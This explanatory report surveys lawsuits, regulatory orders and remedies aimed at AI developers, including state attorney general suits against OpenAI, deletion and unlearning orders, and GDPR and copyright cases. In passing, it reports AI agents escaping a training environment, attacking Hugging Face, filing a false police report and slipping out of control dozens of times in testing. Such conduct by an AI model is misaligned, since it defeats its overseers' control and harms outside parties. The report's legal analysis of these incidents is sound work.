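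In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit on two parts of the standing test, injury and remedy. Hunt had alleged that AI "could" disrupt jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, which the court found too speculative. These harms would also affect Hunt no differently from any other resident. Hunt's expertise did not give Hunt standing, because experts also need a personal stake. On remedy, an order against OpenAI would leave other companies free to offer similar systems in Hawaii.

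Hunt replied that in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge the government's inaction on greenhouse gases even though new rules would solve only part of the problem. The court hearing Hunt's case answered that Congress had specifically authorised such challenges. It also quoted a California judge who had told other plaintiffs worried about AI that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The court let Hunt try again, and Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt filed an amended complaint that October.

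The rule can make it hard to sue over the kind of risk that worries Häggström. If a model endangers everybody equally, each person's complaint can look like a general one, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left alive to bring a suit. But the law doesn't reject claims merely because many people share them. If a factory poisons a city's water, every resident who drinks it has a personal injury. Hunt's more serious problem was the lack of evidence that any particular harm was imminent. A claimant who could show that a specific model was about to attack a specific hospital would have a much better case.

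In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, the groups want the court to suspend further AI development.

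The groups avoid the federal test, but California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverted to counter the practice it is suing over can count as such a loss. Even if the groups can show one, they must still persuade the judge that halting five companies' work is a proportionate response to it.

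### Why a state can sue without being hurt

An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state, can sue without finding an injured resident to represent. The office usually has three grounds for suing.

The first is consumer protection law, which typically lets the attorney general seek penalties and injunctions against deceptive or unfair business practices. The state must prove the practice, but often doesn't have to prove that any buyer lost money. If a developer advertised the drain chatbot as safe for household advice while knowing about the one bad answer in fifty, the state could act before anyone mixed the chemicals.

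Public nuisance, an older ground, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. The state can ask a court to order the defendant to end the nuisance, which lawyers call abatement.

A state can also sue to protect its residents' general health and welfare, an interest that the Supreme Court treats as the state's own. Lawyers call this *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country". This lets a state raise the widely shared concerns that defeated Hunt's case, but it must still prove a breach of some law.

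In most states, voters elect the attorney general and can vote out one who abuses the office. Being elected gives attorneys general a direct mandate to enforce the state's laws, which campaigners lack, though that mandate comes from the voters of only one state. Facing election also gives them a reason to choose unpopular defendants and announce dramatic demands shortly before a vote.

### Florida's attempt to stop new models

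Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, after state officials reviewed the accused Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office says it enforces the state's consumer protection act in the public interest and alleges that OpenAI misled Floridians about how safe and reliable ChatGPT was. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state makes ten claims, including negligence and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI has said ChatGPT was not responsible for the shooting.

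On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction that would apply while the case continued. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six terms:

| Subject | What OpenAI would have to do |
|---|---|
| New models | Develop none without independent outside safeguards and approval |
| Minors | Stop offering ChatGPT to them in Florida |
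| Data from children under 13 | Stop collecting it in Florida without first giving written notice of what it collects and how it uses it |
| Safety claims | Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and warn users of its faults |
| Human attributes | Stop claiming that ChatGPT has human qualities it lacks |
| Engagement | Stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged |

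Most of these terms concern a product that OpenAI sells to Floridians, as is normal in a consumer protection suit. The first term would go much further by covering research models that no Floridian can use and giving a veto to an outside body not named in the reported terms.

Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the state law behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", but OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. Florida would have a stronger case if it asked the court to keep unapproved models off the Florida market. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) describes the motion as asking for just that, and objects that it would not affect rival chatbots.

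The motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. One of its board members, Paul Christiano, had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them. Florida argued that the company had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely.

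These statements are good evidence of danger, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's risks to a court that might stop it. But they are weak evidence of consent, because OpenAI had called for industry-wide rules and had never agreed to take orders from Florida, whereas Odysseus chose his crew and told them what to do.

OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models the previous Friday, after an agent got out of a training environment and reached a public chatbot. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The pause makes an emergency order less urgent but does not replace one, because OpenAI alone decides when the pause ends. Courts are generally reluctant to dismiss a case just because the defendant has stopped temporarily.

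The latest reported ruling is only about which court should hear the case. OpenAI had moved it to federal court, but in September Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back, finding that the company had clearly failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction. The motion was before Judge Heather Beato in a Florida state court on 6 October, and no decision has been reported since.

Florida's governor had appointed Uthmeier in January 2025, and CBS News' *Judge declines to immediately halt Hope Florida ads* describes him as in the middle of an election campaign in October 2026. When he filed the motion, voters had not yet chosen him, and he had an obvious reason to seek their attention. This gives the judge reason to look closely at why the state needs the motion's first term now and from only one company, though it does not make Uthmeier's evidence false or the motion unlawful.

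### Eight more states, then California

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, while OpenAI markets it as safe. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and that some also want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly took unlawfully from minors.

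These demands are much narrower than Florida's and easier to defend. A judge can compare an advertisement with what the company knew, and an order to stop a false claim leaves the model running. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers that many rivals lack, and repeated its call for industry-wide policies.

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general backed a 2023 action against Meta. A bipartisan coalition would be less open to the suspicion that officials are attacking a company for political reasons.

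The Meta cases also suggest that the new ones may end in settlements. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement can go into more detail about a product than a judge might, but the public has to trust the negotiators, and the terms bind only one company. Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

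California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about how OpenAI tests its models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the company told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

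The state is asking for injunctions, any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the injunctions would probably matter more than the penalties. The penalties could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or affected customer separately.

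OpenAI's spokesman said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Prosecutors don't have to sue everyone at once, and OpenAI's agents carried out this attack. But if other developers' tests were equally careless, California should explain why it hasn't sued them.

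California had little financial reason to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is therefore less likely to have been for show, though an official can also win votes by standing up to a rich local company.

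Attorneys general sometimes intervene in cases that other people started. In December, several opposed the bankruptcy sale of the chatbot company Character.AI's business in two deals worth $44.7 million. They and a consumer data watchdog asked for another week before the judge considered the sales, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

### Who can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose

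The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also act to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, a power separate from protecting its customers. OpenAI began as a Delaware non-profit based in California, with the purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees misuse its property. Because a charity meant to benefit all of humanity has no such beneficiaries, the law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting its assets for the public.

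That power gave the two states a say when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a conventional company that could attract more investment. OpenAI at first planned to end the non-profit's control, but gave up that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices. When it completed the restructuring in October, Delaware issued a statement of no objection and California signed a memorandum of understanding. Between them, the two states obtained several commitments:

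- The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt a model's release.
- Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

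The power to halt a release is stronger than any power the states kept. If the drain chatbot were OpenAI's, neither attorney general could use these terms to order it offline, but either could ask whether the committee had examined the chatbot's advice and whether the directors had put revenue first. The arrangement depends on the Foundation being willing to overrule the company, and nearly the same people sat on both boards when it began.

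Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He accused the company and Altman of abandoning the charity for profit, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal.

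Musk, a donor, got as far as a jury and lost because of the delay, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or establish that only an attorney general may enforce it. For now, though, the two states are the only outside parties with a working arrangement for overseeing that purpose. There is a good argument for keeping it that way, because Musk owned a rival AI company and a donor has a weaker claim to speak for humanity than an elected official does. Even so, a Delaware attorney general answers to only about a million people.

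### State AI laws and the federal threat to them

California and New York have also passed laws aimed at the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Developers must normally report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

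New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban.

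Neither law gives officials an express power to withdraw a model, shut it down or require retraining. Officials can punish a developer for hiding an incident or ignoring its own framework, but a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it may escape punishment. The maximum fines are much smaller than those the European Commission can impose. This helps explain why attorneys general have turned to old consumer and nuisance laws, under which a judge can order a company to change what it does.

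The Trump administration wants to replace state AI rules with a single national standard. Congress can do this through pre-emption, where a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, the president signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant state ones". The president also used the order to tell the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

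An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Without either, the states can go on enforcing their laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 4 December 2026) still described the eight states as not having waited for federal AI rules.

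Suing a state to stop it from suing a company is also difficult. In 2025 the federal government sued Hawaii to stop it from suing oil companies over climate change. Hawaii argued that the government lacked standing, and the judge dismissed the case (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026).

A national standard has advantages, because a developer cannot easily build one model to satisfy fifty different judges. But a weak national standard that also overrode state consumer law would be much worse for the neighbour in the drain case, who would lose her state's protection and might get little in return. General laws against deception probably have a better chance of surviving than a state's attempt to control how a company trains its models in other states.

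### Whether judges can supervise model design

OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that courts should leave such matters to politicians, since a judge could not decide them without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests" (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments*, 2025). The court did not rule on this argument because it had already decided the case on Hunt's lack of standing.

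If the argument covers every complaint about design, it would also rule out suits over cars, drugs and machinery, whose design American courts have judged for decades. In many states the jury asks whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A jury could do the same with the drain advice by hearing what a filter would have cost, how often it would have worked and how many harmless answers it would have blocked. If the developer loses, it pays damages and chooses how to avoid paying again.

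Courts are also good at finding out what happened, because they can make a developer hand over internal emails and test results and make its engineers testify under oath. Both sides get a hearing, the judge usually has to give reasons, and the loser can appeal, so a court meets most of the procedural tests that Lutnick's letter failed.

An injunction that governs future models is harder to write and enforce. The judge would have to define in advance what counts as safe enough, without a published standard, and then check compliance as the technology changes. Florida's first term, "independent approval," means little until someone decides who approves, what tests they use and how many failures they allow. A judge who left those decisions to an outside firm would be giving it a power that no legislature had created.

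Most of the people affected by a court's order may also not be parties to the case. A clinic in another state that depends on ChatGPT has no automatic right to take part in Florida's lawsuit. With ten states suing OpenAI separately, one judge could require the model to end conversations about suicide immediately while another required it to keep talking and offer help.

Judges can reduce these problems by ordering results and leaving the method to the developer. In California's case, for example, the court could require OpenAI to test dangerous models only in environments that an independent expert has tried to break out of, and to tell outside victims within a day if an agent escapes. The judge could appoint the expert, hear objections to the expert's reports and revise the order every few months. OpenAI could still choose its own training methods, and the state could prove a breach without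 predicting a catastrophe.

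## Orders to delete data, delete models or retrain

Some of the states suing OpenAI want it to delete personal information that it allegedly took from minors. But once a developer has trained a model on someone's information, deleting the files doesn't change the model. People who want the information gone may therefore ask for an order to delete or retrain the model.

### Why an order might extend to the model

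A court might make a developer erase stolen patient records while the developer goes on selling a diagnostic model trained on them. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that such a company has laundered the benefit of its wrongdoing into a permanent asset. It warns that taking data without permission becomes a rational strategy if the expected penalty is lower than the price of a licence.

If a licence would have cost €5 million and regulators catch one thief in four, stealing is profitable unless the penalty is above €20 million. Losing a model worth €100 million would deter the developer, but so would a €25 million fine, which would let hospitals that use the model keep it. Deterrence is therefore a reason for a heavy penalty, but a reason for deletion mainly where the law caps fines too low.

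A different argument for such orders is that the wrong may be continuing, as it is when a model can reproduce a patient's file. It applies even to an innocent developer, such as one that bought the records from a hospital that lied about having consent. But it doesn't apply if the weights retain nothing about the patient, even though the developer may still have benefited from the records.

Deleting a model can also destroy far more than the developer gained from the stolen records. If those records were one in every ten million training documents, deletion also destroys what the developer made from all the lawful documents, and takes the service from everyone who relies on it. Disgorgement normally requires a wrongdoer to give up only the profits of the wrong.

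The number of disputed documents is a poor measure of how much they contributed to a model. Ten thousand scans of a rare tumour might be a tiny share of the training data but the only reason the model can recognise that tumour. A court could ask the developer to train two small models, one with the disputed data and one without, and compare them. If the difference is negligible, a payment looks fairer than deletion, unless the model is still exposing somebody's private information.

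### What a developer can do short of deletion

| Measure | What the developer does | What happens to the data's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model without the data and destroys the old weights | It goes, unless copies of the data remain elsewhere in the training set |
| Partial retraining | Retrains only the component that learned from the data | It goes, but only if the developer kept the components separate from the start |
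| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights to imitate a model that never saw the data | It shrinks, by an amount that is hard to measure |
| Output filter | Blocks answers that contain the data | It stays in the weights |

Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a form of partial retraining in *Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a developer randomly divides a million records into ten parts of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, it runs all ten models and takes the most common answer.

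Someone whose record is in part 4 asks the developer to delete it. The developer erases the record, trains a new model on the other 99,999 records in that part, and destroys the old model. The other nine models were not trained on the record, so they can stay as they are. If training all ten models takes 30 days, retraining one takes three.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If ten people ask at once, each part has about a 35% chance of containing none of their records, so the developer should expect to retrain six or seven parts. With fifty requests, it will probably have to retrain all ten. Sorting the data by source can help. If a publisher withdraws its whole archive and all of it is in part 4, the developer has to retrain only that part, which is a tenth of the work of full retraining.

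The method has serious drawbacks for a large language model. Each component learns from only a tenth of the data, which usually makes it worse, and the developer has to run ten models to answer one question. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests on simple shopping records, retraining this way was 4.6 times faster than starting again, but on a large collection of images it was only about 1.4 times faster. The method also doesn't help with a model that has already been trained on all the data together.

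Approximate unlearning takes much less computation and can start from an ordinary model, but the evidence on how well it works is discouraging. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight methods on models that had learned from news articles or Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided leaving strong signs that the text had been in the training data. Many also made the models worse at other things, and the methods worked poorly when removal requests were repeated.

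In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the information was gone. They restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the methods had apparently hidden most of the information without removing it. Both studies used models much smaller than today's best, and newer methods may do better. But a developer that offers unlearning as an alternative to deletion should have to show that its own method removes the information.

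It is hard to show that a model has unlearned data. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never been trained on that data, but the only sure way to know how such a model would behave is to train one, and unlearning is supposed to avoid that expense. Information also tends to appear in several places. After unlearning one article about a court case, a model may still give the defendant's name because it was trained on five others that include it. So may a model that the developer has fully retrained without that article.

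A filter can be enough to stop a chatbot from telling strangers a patient's diagnosis, but it gives no protection once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

### The Federal Trade Commission's settlements

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so privacy enforcement has fallen largely to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as a company breaking its own privacy policy. For years the FTC made such companies delete the data but let them keep what they had built with it. The law firm Weil (2021) notes that Google and YouTube kept their algorithms after a case about children's privacy.

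In 2019 the agency went further and ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the algorithms it had derived from that data (Gesser, Rubin and Gressel). The company was already bankrupt and didn't contest the case.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, was still in business when the FTC accused it of misleading customers about facial recognition. Its 2021 settlement required it to destroy, within 90 days, any model developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawfully collected data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company reported in January 2022 that it had done so. This report is good evidence that the order had an effect, though outsiders can hardly check that nobody kept a copy.

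Because of the words "in part", the FTC does not have to measure how much the data contributed, but a single customer's photo could also force the deletion of a model that learned from millions of others. That seems tolerable for an app that trained on its own customers' albums, but it would be drastic for a general-purpose model. Developers also use the output of one model to train the next, so a strict reading could require them to destroy several generations of models.

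Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Hutson and Winters (2022), in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, trace its use from Cambridge Analytica to Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) argues that the remedy changed companies' calculations because they now risked losing a vital asset, whereas before they had risked a fairly small fine.

The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned the company's use of facial recognition as well as how it got its data. The agency alleged that the technology had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), Rite Aid had to delete the biometric data it had improperly collected and dismantle the AI tools built with them. The law article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* separates deletion ordered because of how data were obtained from deletion ordered because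 of how a tool was used. The distinction is useful because a developer can fix a harmful use by making the tool accurate or no longer using it, but neither step makes up for having improperly taken the data.

Except for Cambridge Analytica, these companies agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that contested it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions in court did not let it recover money. A developer could argue that taking away a model because it is profitable is much like recovering money. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the model was still harming people, since injunctions exist to stop continuing wrongs.

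The agency has also become less eager to burden AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to review more than a dozen final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. The first order the FTC set aside was against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. Mintz (2026) points out that the FTC rarely sets aside an order unless the company asks. The Rytr order did not require the company to delete a model, however, so the decision to set it aside is weak evidence about whether the FTC would still seek deletion.

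In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, contrary to its privacy policy. In a March 2026 case, OkCupid and its owner, Match, settled with the FTC without a financial penalty. The terms the FTC publicised forbid them to misrepresent how they handle personal data. Some Democrats complained that the settlement was too weak.

Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). A single member of Congress cannot order a company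 to delete anything. Clarifai may have had little to lose, since it had received the photos twelve years earlier.

### Rights and powers under European data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can object when a developer relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use their personal data. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. People can also demand erasure in certain circumstances, including when the developer obtained or used the data unlawfully. Each person's claim covers only their own data, so a regulator may have to deal with a model trained on millions of people's data.

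In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national regulators, says a regulator may fine a developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing that part is impossible, the regulator may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both. It must consider whether the order is proportionate, given the danger to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the developer could remedy the breach by retraining the model.

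Under these criteria, the diagnostic model built on stolen patient records could well face deletion if it reproduced them, because the data are sensitive and the breach is serious. A model that picked up a few thousand email addresses from public websites probably would not. Feasibility should count for less if the developer caused the difficulty by mixing its data together.

The legal consequences depend on whether personal data remain in the model's weights. If they do, an order to erase the data also prevents the developer from using them through the model. Another company that runs the model must check for itself where the data came from, and it can hardly claim ignorance once a regulator or court has ruled against the developer. If the developer can prove that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, though regulators can still act against the original data collection.

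Under the European approach, the main problem with running the model is therefore that it continues to expose people's data. The FTC's deletion orders were also meant to stop companies from profiting from the data, so an anonymous model built on stolen data would be easier to keep in Europe than under an order like the one against Everalbum.

The opinion also suggests ways to avoid the problem. A developer could wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object while their data can still be erased by deleting a file. It could also let people opt out without giving a reason, or replace names in the training data with invented ones. These steps cost much less than retraining, so a developer that skipped them has weaker grounds to complain about the cost of a later order.

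### Italy against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used these powers more boldly than most. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, ten days after a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI suspended the service in Italy, agreed to changes and restored it within weeks. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data. The Garante also ordered a six-month publicity campaign, but did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain anything.

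On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision against OpenAI by the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator. Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator when its service crosses borders. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its base in February 2024, after the Garante opened formal proceedings but before it reached a decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete. The court found no legal basis for this argument and held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland's regulator (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

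The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds (PPC Land, 2026), so nobody has decided whether the training was lawful. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), thinks the ruling is in practice a defeat on the merits for the regulator. That may be too strong, because Ireland can still take up the questions the court left open. But OpenAI has long since replaced the models it offered in 2022, so an order to retrain them would now achieve little.

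The ruling gives a company under investigation a reason to open an office in the country whose regulator it prefers, though the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. One lead regulator does make sense for orders against a model. If Italy ordered a developer to retrain a model without certain data and France ordered it to keep the data but add a filter, the developer could not obey both orders with a single model.

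The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became hugely popular in January 2025. It sent the company questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that existing users could still log in through the website. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly serving people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. Among other breaches, it cited an inadequate privacy policy, available only in English, and the storage of data in China.

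DeepSeek's claim that it was not in Italy is hard to take seriously, since people in Italy were logging in. But the order amounted to withdrawing the service from one country. It did not affect the model, whose weights DeepSeek had published for anyone to download. An Italian company could run a copy on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force a year later. South Korea's regulator, by contrast, got DeepSeek to make changes and resume service within ten weeks. The paper attributes the difference partly to the South Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market. Worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after the model's release, so DeepSeek could evidently grow without Italy.

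### Copyright and the Anthropic settlement

Authors have had more success getting money than getting models changed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, three writers sued on behalf of a large class whose books Anthropic had copied. A 2025 ruling by the original judge, summarised in a later order in the case, shaped the outcome. The judge held that using the writers' books to train language models was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that downloading millions of books from pirate libraries to build a permanent collection was not.

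Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and all copies made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve evidence. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) describes these terms and mentions no duty to destroy or retrain a model.

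The fair-use ruling largely explains that omission. If the training was lawful, the wrong lay in how Anthropic acquired the books in its library, and destroying the library ends that wrong. Anthropic has also stated that it did not train any commercially released model on any part of either pirate collection. The judge had found that Anthropic copied some pirated books for training, so unreleased models may have been trained on them.

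Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes a calculation that puts the payment at about $3,100 per book. By default, authors split this equally with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force. Authors whose publishers never registered the copyright get nothing, though Anthropic treated their books the same way. In August, a class member appealed against that exclusion, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees, and the appeal may delay payment for everyone.

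The settlement covers only what Anthropic did up to 25 August 2025, and authors can still sue over what its models produce. Such a claim could lead to an order against a model, because US law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to make them. Congress wrote this law with printing plates and film negatives in mind, but a lawyer could argue that a model that outputs whole chapters is the modern equivalent.

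In November 2025, two European courts reached different results on whether a model can itself be a copy. In a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them in response to simple requests. It held that the weights therefore contained copies, and ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and pay damages. On that reasoning, an output filter would not be enough, because the copy would remain in the weights. The ruling was open to appeal.

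In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

These decisions can be reconciled on their facts. GEMA showed the court that the chatbot reproduced its lyrics nearly word for word, whereas the London judge found that the image model had never stored the photographs. An author's claim against a model, like the patient's, is strongest when the model still contains recognisable material from that person. Even then, the remedy should be proportionate to the infringement, and infringing copyright in nine songs hardly justifies destroying everything else a model has learned.

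### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from websites and social media, and uses them to help police forces identify people. It says it has more than 60 billion images. In October 2022 France's data protection authority fined it €20 million and gave it two months to comply with an order, after which it would owe €100,000 a day. According to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, the company sent no proof of compliance. The authority then demanded another €5.2 million, equal to 52 days of the daily penalty.

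Clearview's chief executive denied that EU privacy law applied to the company and said it had no customers or offices in France, Fortune (2024) reports. The Dutch authority fined it a further €30.5 million in 2024. The privacy group noyb has filed a criminal complaint and says that Clearview owes more than $100 million in Europe, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*.

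The company's defence is unconvincing. People in France have the same interest in controlling pictures of their faces wherever Clearview keeps them, and the GDPR expressly covers foreign companies that monitor behaviour in the EU. Clearview could argue more convincingly that nobody can tell from a face whether the person lives in France. But if a company cannot tell which photographs it must delete, it has chosen a risky way to collect them.

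Clearview has nothing in the EU for regulators to seize, so they would have to collect its fines in the United States, where, as Solomon (2025) explains, they have no direct power to take a company's assets. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. Large companies with European offices also leave many GDPR fines unpaid for years, but usually because they are appealing, and a regulator that wins can then collect.

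Pi and colleagues observe that regulators in this position can end up acting "from below", much as campaigners do. They still have power over people and organisations within their jurisdiction, although using it does not itself delete any photographs. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect fines, and a criminal case could make it risky for the company's managers to visit Europe.

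Americans who sued Clearview under privacy laws such as the one in Illinois did so in a court that could issue binding orders against the company. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement that a federal judge approved in March 2025 gave them a claim to 23% of the company's value. The people in the photographs will therefore get more money if Clearview prospers, though many of them wanted to stop its business.

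## Auditors and independent evaluators

Everalbum reported that it had destroyed its facial-recognition models, and Clarifai certified that it had deleted the OkCupid photos. The people in the pictures have to trust both companies' statements unless an outside party can check them.

An auditor checking that a developer has deleted a model would need access to the company's servers, enough competence to recognise a renamed copy, and the authority to have any copy destroyed. A party can have one of these without the others. A thief who has stolen a model's weights has access, a retired engineer who reads test results as a hobby has competence, and a consumer ministry has authority but may employ nobody who understands the model. Most evaluators of AI models get whatever access the developer allows and cannot require the developer to do anything.

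### From appointment to consequence

Accountants, aircraft inspectors and AI evaluators go through much the same stages, but accountants and aircraft inspectors have far more law behind them.
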